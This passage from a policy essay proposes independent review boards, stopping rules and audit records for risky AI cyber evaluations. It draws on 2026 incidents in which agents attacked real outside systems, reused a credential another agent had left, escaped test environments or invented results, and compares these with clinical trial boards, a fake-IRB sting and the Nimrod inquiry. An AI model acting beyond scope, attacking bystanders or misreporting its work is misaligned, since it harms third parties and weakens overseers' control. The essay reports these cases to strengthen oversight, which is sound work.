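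But publishing reasons doesn't protect a stranger whom the agent attacks, and an evaluator that cares little about its reputation can publish a bad reason and run the test anyway. The board should therefore have a veto over tests whose added risk exceeds the fixed ceiling proposed earlier, and over tests that could seriously harm people who haven't agreed to take part. Requiring five of the seven votes would prevent a bare majority of nervous members from using it. When the board refuses a test, it should publish what it expects the world to lose by not running it and which changes would lead it to approve, so that members have to answer for refusals as well as approvals.

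## Review while the tests run and when conditions change

Even a board with a veto bases its vote on a description of the model, the tools and a sandbox that somebody checked on a certain date. Any of these can change before the last run ends. For example, AISI's decision to allow open internet access became wrong even though nobody had changed it.

Evaluators of the most advanced models face this problem constantly, because they choose the models that earlier tests reveal least about. In October 2024 AISI wrote that it had spent its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. By May 2026 it was reporting that, in one narrow set of tests, the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months. If that length doubles every four months, an approval that lasts a year will end up covering agents that can complete tasks eight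 times as long as when it was granted.

A newer model isn't reliably safer either. The two analyses of the July incident found less out-of-scope behaviour in newer models. But on 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people install. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A board can't safely apply an estimate for one model to a newer or older one.

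### Changes that should reopen the case

A *review trigger* is a change that requires the evaluator to bring its case back to the board. When the board approves the test, it should agree on a list of triggers and specify, by name or job, who must report each one, because people tend to assume that someone else has reported a change they can all see.

| Change | Example | Who must watch for it |
|---|---|---|
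| Different model or version | The evaluator replaces an older model with Mythos 5 | The head of the test; the developer must announce updates |
| More tools, time or computing power | An agent that had an hour now has two days | The engineer who maintains the agent's software |
| Safeguard removed or broken | The monitor stops recording overnight | The security team |
| Rebuilt or borrowed environment | A contractor moves the cyber range to new machines | Whoever signed the last connection test |
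| Out-of-scope action or near-miss | The network blocks an agent's message to a stranger | The person monitoring the runs |
| Similar failure elsewhere | Another evaluator's agents attack a real company | A named member of staff, and the board's secretary |
| Change in the outside world | A real company registers the fictional target's web address | The engineer, on the morning of the first run |
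| Smaller benefit | The developer releases the model before the test ends | The head of the test |
| Time | Three months have passed since approval | The board's secretary |

More computing power is on the list because AISI has found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured capability. An evaluator who doubles the limit is in effect testing a stronger agent, even though the model is the same.

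The incidents of July 2026 show why failures elsewhere belong on the list. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion four days before AISI's agents began attacking outsiders, so this trigger could have sent AISI's exercise back for review in time. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and knew by the next day that Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders, but it published nothing until 30 July. Anthropic reports notifying Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but does not mention warning other evaluators of the same models. A developer that halts its own tests of a model should have to tell every outside evaluator of that model the same day.

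Some of the monitoring can be automated with a script that compares each run's settings with those the board approved and blocks the run if they differ. The decision about whether a change matters is then not left to the head of the test, who has the most reason to think it is too small to matter.

A seven-member board can't meet for every software update, and if it tried, its members would soon approve changes without reading them. The chair and one technical member could instead decide within a working day whether a change affects any claim in the case. The full board would meet only if they decide it does, or if another member asks for a meeting after seeing their decision.

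### How a clinical trial board decides to stop

Medicine has a well-established way of reviewing an experiment while it runs. A large drug trial usually has a *data and safety monitoring board*, a small group of doctors, statisticians and sometimes an ethicist who do not work on the trial. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who takes the drug and who takes a placebo, but a separate statistician gives the board interim results that compare the two groups. The board discusses them in private, then recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor makes the final decision.

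The board agrees on *stopping boundaries* before it sees any results. A board that looks often enough will eventually see something alarming by chance. If a drug does nothing and the board compares the groups ten times at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, it has about a 19% chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once. The boundaries correct for this, often by requiring very strong evidence early on and less later. They also make it harder for members to rationalize continuing a trial they had hoped would succeed.

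The Women's Health Initiative hormone trial, part of a US government research programme, shows how this works. It tested whether oestrogen combined with progestin would prevent heart disease in healthy women after menopause. Rossouw, Anderson, Prentice and colleagues reported the results in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002). Of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, 8,506 received the hormones and 8,102 a placebo. The researchers planned to follow them for about eight and a half years.

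The designers expected fewer heart attacks and feared more breast cancer, so they gave breast cancer its own boundary for harm. To show whether the treatment did more harm than good overall, they also created a *global index*, which counted the first time each woman had any of eight serious events: heart disease, stroke, a blood clot in the lungs, breast cancer, bowel cancer, cancer of the womb lining, a hip fracture, or death from another cause.

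The board reviewed the data twice a year. In autumn 1999 it saw small but consistent signs of harm to the heart and blood vessels, although no boundary had been crossed. It had the researchers tell the participants about them in 2000 and again in 2001, and let the trial continue because the overall balance was still uncertain.

At the tenth interim analysis, on 31 May 2002, the breast-cancer result crossed the boundary for harm. Its *z* score, which measures how many standard errors a result lies from no difference, was 3.19, and the boundary was 2.32. The global index also pointed towards harm, at 1.62. The board recommended stopping, and the women learned in July that they should stop taking the pills. They had taken part for an average of 5.2 years.

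| Event | Hormones, per 10,000 women a year | Placebo, per 10,000 women a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 37 | 30 | +7 |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 | +8 |
| Blood clot in the lungs | 16 | 8 | +8 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 | +8 |
| Bowel cancer | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Global index | 170 | 151 | +19 |

The risk to any one woman was small, and the estimates were uncertain. The hormones raised the rate of breast cancer by 26%, with a conventional 95% confidence interval from no increase to 59%. The global index also treated a hip fracture as equal to a stroke, which many patients would dispute. But the designers had chosen this weighting before anyone knew whether it would favor the treatment, so nobody could adjust it to get the result they wanted.

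The stop also did not extend to a parallel trial that gave oestrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy. The board let that trial continue because its balance of harms and benefits was still unclear.

### What carries over to AI tests

In an AI test, the interim data are the transcripts, the network logs and the alerts that staff dismissed. The board should see them in full, as a clinical trial's board sees the unblinded results. But a board that met twice a year would be too slow to stop an agent, since the most serious attack in AISI's exercise lasted 34 hours. Staff and automatic monitors therefore have to stop the runs, under rules the board has approved, and the board then decides whether and how they may restart.

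A trial board also has to wait for statistics because women who take a placebo get breast cancer too. There is no such background rate of AI agents sending malware to strangers from an evaluator's machines, so a single case shows that something has gone wrong. The hormone trial could continue in 2000 with a warning to its participants, but an evaluator can't warn bystanders when nobody knows whom the agent will target. Both differences call for a much lower threshold for stopping an evaluation.

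For a cyber test with some access to the internet, the rule might read as follows:

1. The evaluator starts with ten runs. No more begin until two people have read all ten transcripts and the network logs.
2. If an agent acts on any real person or system outside the scope, staff stop every run at once. Only the board can approve a restart.
3. If the controls block out-of-scope attempts in three or more of the ten runs, the next batch waits until the evaluator has explained them to the chair.
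4. If the monitor fails, the runs stop automatically.

The second condition is like the breast-cancer boundary, except that a single event crosses it. The third serves part of the global index's purpose by catching a pattern of lesser events. Suppose the evaluator expects blocked attempts in 5% of runs. At that rate, three or more runs in a batch of ten would have blocked attempts only about 1% of the time, compared with about 62% if the true rate were 30%.

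At the 21% rate at which Mythos 5 went out of scope in July, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs does so is

> 1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.905

or about 90%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates and batch sizes. The 8% is the rate for all seven models in AISI's exercise together, and the 1% is invented.

| Share of runs that go out of scope | At least one in 3 runs | At least one in 10 runs | At least one in 20 runs |
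|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 8% | 22.1% | 56.6% | 81.1% |
| 21% | 50.7% | 90.5% | 99.1% |

A first batch of ten usually catches frequent misbehaviour but can easily miss rare misbehaviour. A clean batch therefore justifies running another under the same rules, but not leaving the agents unsupervised.

The assumption that runs are independent is wrong for AISI's exercise, because three agents reused a credential that another agent had left in public. Two of the three ran Mythos 5. If those two would otherwise have stayed in scope, the rate falls from nine in 43 to seven in 43, and the chance that the first ten runs reveal the problem falls to about 83%. Readers also miss some affected runs. If they noticed only half, they would have about a 67% chance of finding one in the first ten at a true rate of 21%.

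Staff should remove whatever the agents left behind, including accounts, files and messages, before the next batch starts. Otherwise agents in the second batch will have help that the first batch lacked, and the risk will grow as the test goes on.

A batch can also do harm before anyone reads it. At a rate of 21%, ten simultaneous runs would produce 2.1 out-of-scope runs on average. If the evaluator ran three, read them, and ran the other seven only if the first three were clean, the average would fall to about 1.4, with the same 90% chance of finding the problem. This adds one more pause for reading. A pause of a day or two is easy to fit into an exercise that compares two cyber ranges, but it is a significant delay for an evaluator with ten days before a model's release.

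Researchers who see a trial's interim results may change the experiment until they like the outcome, which is partly why trials keep them blind. The same risk applies here, but an evaluator can't be kept blind because it has to read its transcripts. It could rewrite an instruction after a disappointing batch and present the whole series as one test. To prevent this, it should record every change it makes between batches and report the earlier and later results separately.

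### AISI's changes of October 2026

Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at the National Cyber Security Centre, said in a centre statement about this and similar incidents that detection after the fact "will not be enough". AISI had relied on that in July. It promised three changes before resuming its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and on 1 October it announced that it had made them.

- **Internet access.** AISI had said it would add fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, where previously it was the default.
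- **Monitoring.** Monitors built for the purpose watch an evaluation as it runs, and can flag or block out-of-scope actions.
- **Test design.** Designers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that an agent can solve the task by the intended route, which the faulty instructions in July had made to look impossible.

AISI said it had also worked with the NCSC to improve how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations. It called all this the first phase of the work and said it could now resume "most evaluation activity", which implies that some of it was still paused.

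These changes address the causes that AISI identified in its incident report. The new default for internet access is probably the most valuable, because under the old one the risk could grow without anyone making a decision. But AISI decided for itself that the changes were good enough to restart. Although the NCSC is a strong technical adviser, it helped make the changes and belongs to the same government, so its support is not an independent review.

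In its incident report, AISI said that it intended to work with METR on an independent review, and that the two were still settling its scope. METR would be reviewing one of its own funders. No findings from such a review appear to have been published by mid-November 2026. On 17 November, AISI's website listed its own analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did (AISI, 2026), but nothing by METR on the incident. METR was also discussing a separate review of Anthropic's incidents, with access to all the transcripts and a chance to query the models involved.

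*Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) also reports that an initial scan of METR's own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and METR promised a fuller account. This is mildly reassuring, but an initial scan by the organisation that ran the tests is weak evidence, especially since Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed an incident.

### The US practices of 16 October

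On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

Before a test begins, the organisation should carry out a structured risk assessment. It should start or resume the test only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA. Independent outside auditors should assess the organisation's controls, monitoring and procedures for detecting incidents. The agencies also recommend placing decoys called "canaries" in the environment to raise an alarm when an agent reaches somewhere it shouldn't.

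The most useful practices for a board are those for restarting after an incident. The National Law Review reports that an organisation should rebuild its systems from verified versions, then check that the monitors, logs, list of permitted sites and shutdown mechanism all work. It should also show that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions, and record its decision and the risk it has accepted. An evaluator that did all this would have most of the documentation a board needs to approve a restart.

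Australian guidance published on 12 November, *Securing AI testing environments*, is also written for the leaders who authorise such tests. It recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures and warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards.

Requiring senior leaders' approval makes sense because they can stop a test and will have to answer for it. But they also set the deadlines and want the results. AISI had itself judged open internet access acceptable, so requiring its leaders' approval might not have prevented the July exercise. An independent board would add a decision by people who gain nothing from the result, and a published objection if the leaders overruled it.

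A board would also consider whether the test is worth running and whether a stranger should bear the risk. An auditor can confirm that the monitor works without considering either question. The board would attach an expiry date and review triggers to the risk assessment. The practices allow one assessment to cover several runs, which is sensible but could bring back AISI's original problem if nobody has to say when the assessment stops being valid.

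The agencies' definition of a control incident is too narrow to use as a trigger. It covers significant "uninstructed" actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator has set, but excludes actions directed by an adversary, for example through commands hidden in a web page. The distinction helps in finding the cause, but the harm to the victim is the same whether or not an attacker directed the action. The definition is also unclear about an agent that follows a note left by another agent, as happened in AISI's exercise. A board's trigger should cover any out-of-scope action, regardless of who or what prompted it.

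### Anthropic's halt and restart

In July, Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, before it knew what had happened. It could do so because it controlled both the tests and the models.

According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, Anthropic temporarily stopped outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused some internal testing. It strengthened its infrastructure and set new requirements for outside organisations that run high-risk tests. The external evaluations have since resumed.

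In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but Captain Compliance reports that it later concluded they had also exposed weaknesses in alignment. A board asked to approve the restart would have wanted evidence on both, because closing the open connection would not fix a model that keeps attacking after recognising that its target is real. The board could have asked Anthropic to run the same models in a closed copy of the environment, with a simulated third-party system within reach, and count how often they attacked it.

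The halt also stopped outsiders from testing unreleased models, including for dangers unrelated to an open network. A board can limit that loss as the hormone trial's board did, by stopping only what the evidence covers. After the Irregular incidents, this would have meant stopping every test that used the same supplier's environments or the same isolation method, while letting tests on machines with no network connection continue.

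### Records for tracing a fault found later

Some faults are discovered only long after the test. Anthropic could find its three incidents within a day because it still had 141,006 runs to search, going back to at least April. It found the fourth in August, about seven months after the incident happened. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, both it and the affected organisation might never have known about the fourth incident.

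To trace a fault, an evaluator has to be able to ask which other runs shared it. For each run, it should keep:

- the exact version of the model, and the instructions the agent received
- the environment it used, who built it, and every network setting with the date it last changed
- the full transcript, including actions that the controls blocked
- every outside connection, and every account, credential or file the agent created elsewhere
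- the board's approval, its conditions, and any later changes.

If the evaluator records each run's settings and the accounts and files its agents used, an engineer who discovers a faulty setting can list every run that used it and everyone those agents may have contacted. The evaluator needs the list of accounts and files to clean up after the agents and warn the right people.

The agents must not be able to alter the logs, and the US practices call for time-stamped records that resist tampering. The evaluator could give the board a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that changes if anyone edits them. The board could then detect tampering without storing the logs itself.

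Keeping everything also creates risks, because transcripts of a cyber test may contain working attack methods, stolen passwords and strangers' personal data. The National Law Review advises organisations to reconcile the US practices with their privacy obligations and deletion schedules before an incident. A reasonable compromise would be to keep complete records for two years with tightly restricted access, but remove personal data once the evaluator has notified the people concerned.

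Outside investigators may also need access to the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which major developers' agents defied their users, escaped a test environment or invented results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. An outside evaluator doesn't hold the model's weights, and the developer may replace or withdraw the tested version within months. The contract for the test should therefore require the developer to preserve that exact version for as long as the evaluator keeps its records.

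## What the record shows about whether such review works

Complete records help investigators trace a failure, but they contain little evidence of the failures a board prevented. If a board persuades an evaluator to close a network and no agent attacks anyone, nobody can tell whether an attack would have happened if the network had stayed open. Failures are easier to document. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 during a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug. The drug's warning label listed some of its serious side effects, but the trial's IRB had not made sure that participants knew about them. Nobody can similarly identify the patients who survived because an IRB insisted on a warning.

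Counting incidents would take far too long to show whether a board works. Suppose that 1% of an evaluator's tests cause an incident without a board and 0.5% with one. An evaluator that runs 40 tests a year would have a 67% chance of a year without incidents if it had no board and an 82% chance if it had one, so a single clean year is very weak evidence that the board helps. Researchers would need about 4,700 tests with a board and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, and that evaluator would take more than a century to run either set.

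Even a comparison that large could mislead. If evaluators send their riskiest tests to the board, reviewed tests may have more incidents than unreviewed ones even if the board helps. Staff also notice more incidents when a board insists on better monitoring. A board's influence is sometimes visible, as when two journals held back the H5N1 papers, but nobody knows whether that delay protected anyone.

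### The undercover test of 2009

The most direct evidence comes from a test in which the investigators knew the right answer beforehand. Between January 2008 and March 2009, Gregory Kutz's special investigations team at GAO, the US federal auditor, invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an address. The company's fictitious product, a device to help women heal after surgery, resembled several of the government's examples of "significant risk" devices. The team wrote a deliberately vague plan for testing it on people, and forged a CV and a medical licence for the researcher in charge.

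The investigators sent the plan to three independent IRBs, private boards that review other organisations' research for a fee. The board that approved it was Coast IRB, of Colorado, according to ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*.

| Board | What it asked for | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast IRB | Simpler wording in the consent form | Approved unanimously | Thought the device was "probably very safe" |
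| Second board | Results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned | Did not approve | Feared infection or sepsis; called the plan "junk" |
| Third board | The surgeon's diagram for recording incisions, and details of times and places | Rejected unanimously | Saw no evidence that the device was safe to implant |

Coast's mistake began when it believed the investigators' false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had already cleared the device for sale. Coast's minutes show that its members took this as proof that they didn't need to assess the device's risk any further. A search of the FDA's online database would have found no record of the clearance. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it believed, without checking, that the Irregular environments were offline.

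After the story became public, Coast said it had trusted its distinguished members' professional credentials. It had been reviewing research for major drug companies, and its website promised a "triple check" for quality. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that Coast announced its closure in April 2009.

### What three boards can show

The test shows that a working board could approve a dangerous plan from a company that didn't exist, but not how often boards do so. One approval from three boards would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%, even if the boards had been chosen at random. The investigators instead chose boards that asked for less paperwork at the start, and such boards may be less thorough than most.

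All three boards depended on clients for their income, but two of them turned this client down, so payment can't be the whole explanation for Coast's leniency. It may still have tempted Coast, which advertised the speed of its reviews.

None of the boards questioned the forged CV or licence. This counts less against the two that refused, because Kutz withdrew the plan before they had finished reviewing it, and they might have checked the documents later. But it shows why a test of this kind should score a board's reasons separately from its decision, since a board can refuse a bad plan and still miss a serious flaw in it.

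The investigators also didn't send the boards a sound plan as a comparison, so a board that refused everything would have looked excellent, even though it would have stopped useful research.

The investigators also tested the government's own checks by setting up a fictitious IRB, which they advertised with the words "Fast Approval!". A real company asked it to add a clinic to trials that involved invasive surgery, and five others enquired. HHS, the US health department, listed the fake board in its online directory. The department then approved an "assurance", a declaration that a research organisation will follow the federal rules, from the fake device company, which had named the fake board as its reviewer.

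HHS told the investigators that three employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, or roughly ten per employee per working day. They checked that the forms were complete but didn't verify the information in them. Yet staff at one of the boards that refused the plan said the assurance number on the company's website had made the company seem credible. A public register of approved AI oversight boards could mislead people in the same way if nobody visited the boards on it.

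### Research on how IRBs work

It is much easier to study how fast and consistent reviews are than how well they protect participants. GAO reported in 1996 that some IRBs spent only a minute or two on each review. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* describes boards that differ in their knowledge, procedures and reading of the rules, and argues that these differences can delay research on improving care.

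When boards disagree about the same plan, at least one of them must be wrong. Coast and the third board, for example, can't both have been right about the device. But agreement doesn't show that boards are right, as the forged licence demonstrates, and a quick review isn't necessarily a bad one. A study that finds boards slow and inconsistent gives researchers good reason to complain, but it doesn't establish whether patients are less safe.

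Charles Lidz and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring protection by observing what boards discussed. Their study, summarised in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, covered 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels consistently discussed the consent form and asked for changes to it in 88% of reviews. Half of the reviews did not compare the risks of the proposed research with its benefits. Where the research carried more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways of reducing it.

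Some members may have weighed the risks privately before the meeting, so their silence doesn't prove neglect. Still, the pattern matches Coast's review, in which the board's only request was about the wording of the consent form. Reviewers can improve a sentence in front of them more easily than they can ask for a missing animal study. An AI board could likewise spend its meeting on how the evaluator describes the sandbox.

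Researchers have long known that there is little evidence on whether review protects participants. The reading list in Penn Medicine's *Resources* includes a 2008 article by Coleman and Bouësseau whose title refers to the "neglected role of outcomes assessment", and Abbott and Grady's 2011 systematic review of studies evaluating IRBs, subtitled "What we know and what we still need to learn".

Twelve years later, GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) counted about 2,300 IRBs in the United States under HHS oversight and found that officials inspected few of them. One agency aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, it would need more than 500 years to visit every board on its own. Penn Medicine's *The Problem* quotes GAO's conclusion that the two responsible agencies, the FDA and the HHS office for research protections, had not assessed how effective IRBs were.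 According to JD Supra, GAO recommended that the agencies look for ways to measure how well boards protect people.

After decades of compulsory review in medicine, the regulators could not say how much harm it prevents. IRBs may well prevent a great deal, but anyone who argues for an AI board by saying that IRBs are known to work is claiming more than the regulators have established.

### The Nimrod safety case

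An accident inquiry can show in detail how a review failed. On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The most likely cause, according to its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, was that fuel overflowed during mid-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot pipe.

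The aircraft already had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. The technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The safety case concluded that the aircraft was safe, although BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified". These included the danger of a fire around the hot pipe, which the ministry's team later rated "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave thought this rating was plainly wrong.

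QinetiQ should have checked that BAE had judged each risk properly and had supplied evidence that the precautions worked. It should also have advised the ministry and asked searching questions. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ never clarified its role, and it sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial handover meeting. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave wrote that BAE misled the other two by deliberately not disclosing how many hazards it had left open. A close reading of the reports would have revealed the number, but the ministry's team, which he said had "outsourced its thinking", hadn't read them closely either.

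QinetiQ's signature made matters worse because it looked like a second check. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project team and an independent adviser each miss a serious hazard 20% of the time. If they read the evidence separately, both will miss it in only 4% of cases. If the adviser signs because the team seems satisfied, the hazard still gets through 20% of the time, but everyone who sees two signatures believes the figure is 4%. With only one signature, they might not have taken the same risks or skipped checks of their own.

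Everybody involved also assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for 30 years, even though fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), by then a judge, recalled that officials had signed off the Nimrod safety case during a PowerPoint session. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write it, and very few knew it existed. He also complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to check whether people had followed the process, not whether the aircraft was safe. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard much the same complaint about the railways.

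An audit of process is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for a review of the results. The ministry's procedure *SMP12* (2007), issued after the Nimrod case was finished, distinguishes an independent auditor, who reviews whether people followed the process, from an independent assessor, who reviews whether the results are reasonable. An oversight board for AI evaluations has to do the assessor's job. It should also state in its opinion which documents its members read and which settings they had someone test, so that nobody gives its signature more weight than it deserves.

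### Objections to the inquiry's account

BAE replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This objection has some merit, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it. Haddon-Cave relied on an earlier military inquiry that had identified the most probable causes, and British and American accident investigators had confirmed its main conclusions. He disagreed with the coroner about the likely source of the fuel. If he was wrong about the cause, he may also have been wrong that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft.

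Other critics dispute the history. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an unsigned web page, argues that the ministry's safety failures began with a 1987 policy, and that Haddon-Cave ignored evidence of this when he dated them to 1998. Another page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, says that he blamed named officers who had no right of reply while he praised people from the earlier period. These are serious complaints about fairness, though they come from campaigners with a settled view. They bear on who deserves the blame for the decline, not on what QinetiQ did with the reports.

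The case is weaker as evidence about safety cases in general. Investigators examined this one closely because an aircraft had crashed, and there is no such inquiry when an adviser spots a hazard and an engineer fixes it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases, and that some critics think they do harm even if one ignores the cost. Haddon-Cave still called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" to discourage authors from assuming from the start that a system is safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to the MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator set up after his review.

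### How AI companies respond to outside findings

Nobody has published a comparable test or inquiry for boards that oversee AI evaluators. The nearest large body of evidence is about what happens after an evaluation. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 18 November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues asked whether AI companies act on the risks that outsiders find.

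They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings. They then narrowed these down:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings about the most advanced models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
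| Of those, findings that met criteria for significant risk set in advance | 179 |
| Significant findings without a documented response | 154 (86%) |

A company's action counted as a response only if it was specific and in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the action publicly and say explicitly that the finding had prompted it. Governments did little better. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

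The definition is rightly strict, because otherwise a company could take credit for any improvement it happened to make. But the 86% would also include any flaw that a company fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so it isn't the share of warnings that companies ignored. It also leaves out findings that evaluators passed on privately. OpenAI's follow-up to METR's recommendations on gpt-oss shows that a company can publicly document how it responds to evaluators, so the lack of such records elsewhere is partly the companies' choice.

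The Belfer Center team's study measures whether developers respond to evaluators, but not whether evaluators would respond to a board or whether a board would find flaws in their tests. The team compares evaluators with established overseers of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and suggests that formal rules on access, response and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. That is a reasonable inference from other industries, but the team's count of AI findings doesn't test it.

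A board could also use the figures to check an evaluator's estimate of how likely its result is to change a decision. Only 25 of the 1,120 findings, or about 2%, were significant and led to a documented response. At most about 6% of reports contained such a finding, assuming each of the 25 came from a different report. These figures would be higher if they included undocumented responses and lower if they counted only changes to a release decision. An evaluator who claims a 30% chance should at least have to explain why its test is so much more likely than most to change a decision.

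### A trial with planted flaws

Researchers could test boards for AI evaluations directly, with a fairer version of what GAO did. They would write twelve realistic protocols, each in a sound version and a version with one serious flaw. The incidents of 2026 supply plenty of flaws to plant:

- The protocol describes the network as closed, but the configuration file leaves a route open.
- The estimate of the chance of an incident comes from runs with an older model.
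- The agent's instructions make the task impossible within the rules.
- The fictional target shares its name with a real company.
- Nobody has tested the monitor that is supposed to stop the agent.

Eight panels would each read all twelve protocols, six sound and six flawed, for a total of 48 reviews of sound protocols and 48 of flawed ones. The researchers would swap the versions between panels so that no protocol was always the flawed one. The three members of each panel could be someone who has tested AI agents, a security engineer and a specialist in research ethics. If each member spent a day per protocol at £1,000 a day, their pay would total £288,000. Teams of evaluators' own staff should read the same files, because their checks are the public's only protection when there is no board. Medicine has hardly ever compared board review with internal checks of this kind.

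Half of the panels could receive only the evaluator's summary and the other half the complete file. If the panels with the complete file caught 18 of their 24 flaws and the others caught 9 of theirs, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, but a result of 18 against 15 would be inconclusive. The trial could therefore detect only a large difference, and somewhat less reliably than these counts suggest, because reviews by the same panel aren't independent.

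Scorers who don't know which version a panel read would record whether the panel named the planted flaw or asked for a check that would have exposed it. They would also record how often the panel refused a sound protocol and how long its review took. The next table uses invented panels to show why all of these measures matter. The last column applies the figures from the earlier discussion of vetoes, in which 90 of 100 proposed tests were good, blocking a good one lost £600,000, and blocking a bad one saved £1.2 million.

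| Panel | Flaws caught, of 6 | Sound protocols refused, of 6 | Days per review | Net effect over 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 6 | 6 | 1 | −£42 million |
| Thorough | 5 | 1 | 15 | +£1 million |
| Quick | 2 | 0 | 3 | +£4 million |

The quick panel ranks above the thorough one, although it misses most of the flaws, because good tests are much more common than bad ones. As in the earlier example, the ranking could reverse if mistaken objections were easy to answer or if there were a risk of catastrophe. The ranking is also based on very few cases. A panel that refuses none of six sound protocols might still refuse more than a third of sound protocols in the long run, so researchers should combine results across panels before drawing conclusions about false alarms.

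Panels that know they are in a trial will search harder than usual. Once permanent boards exist, researchers could avoid this by asking members to agree in advance to occasional planted protocols, then mixing them with real ones. Someone would have to withdraw each planted protocol before anybody ran it.

A trial of this kind covers only flaws that its designers can think of, and it can't show whether an evaluator would act on what the panel found. To track whether evaluators act, a working board could list the safeguards they added at its request. Prevented actions usually leave no record, but if a board had a connection closed and the network log later shows an agent trying to use it, the board very probably prevented an out-of-scope action.
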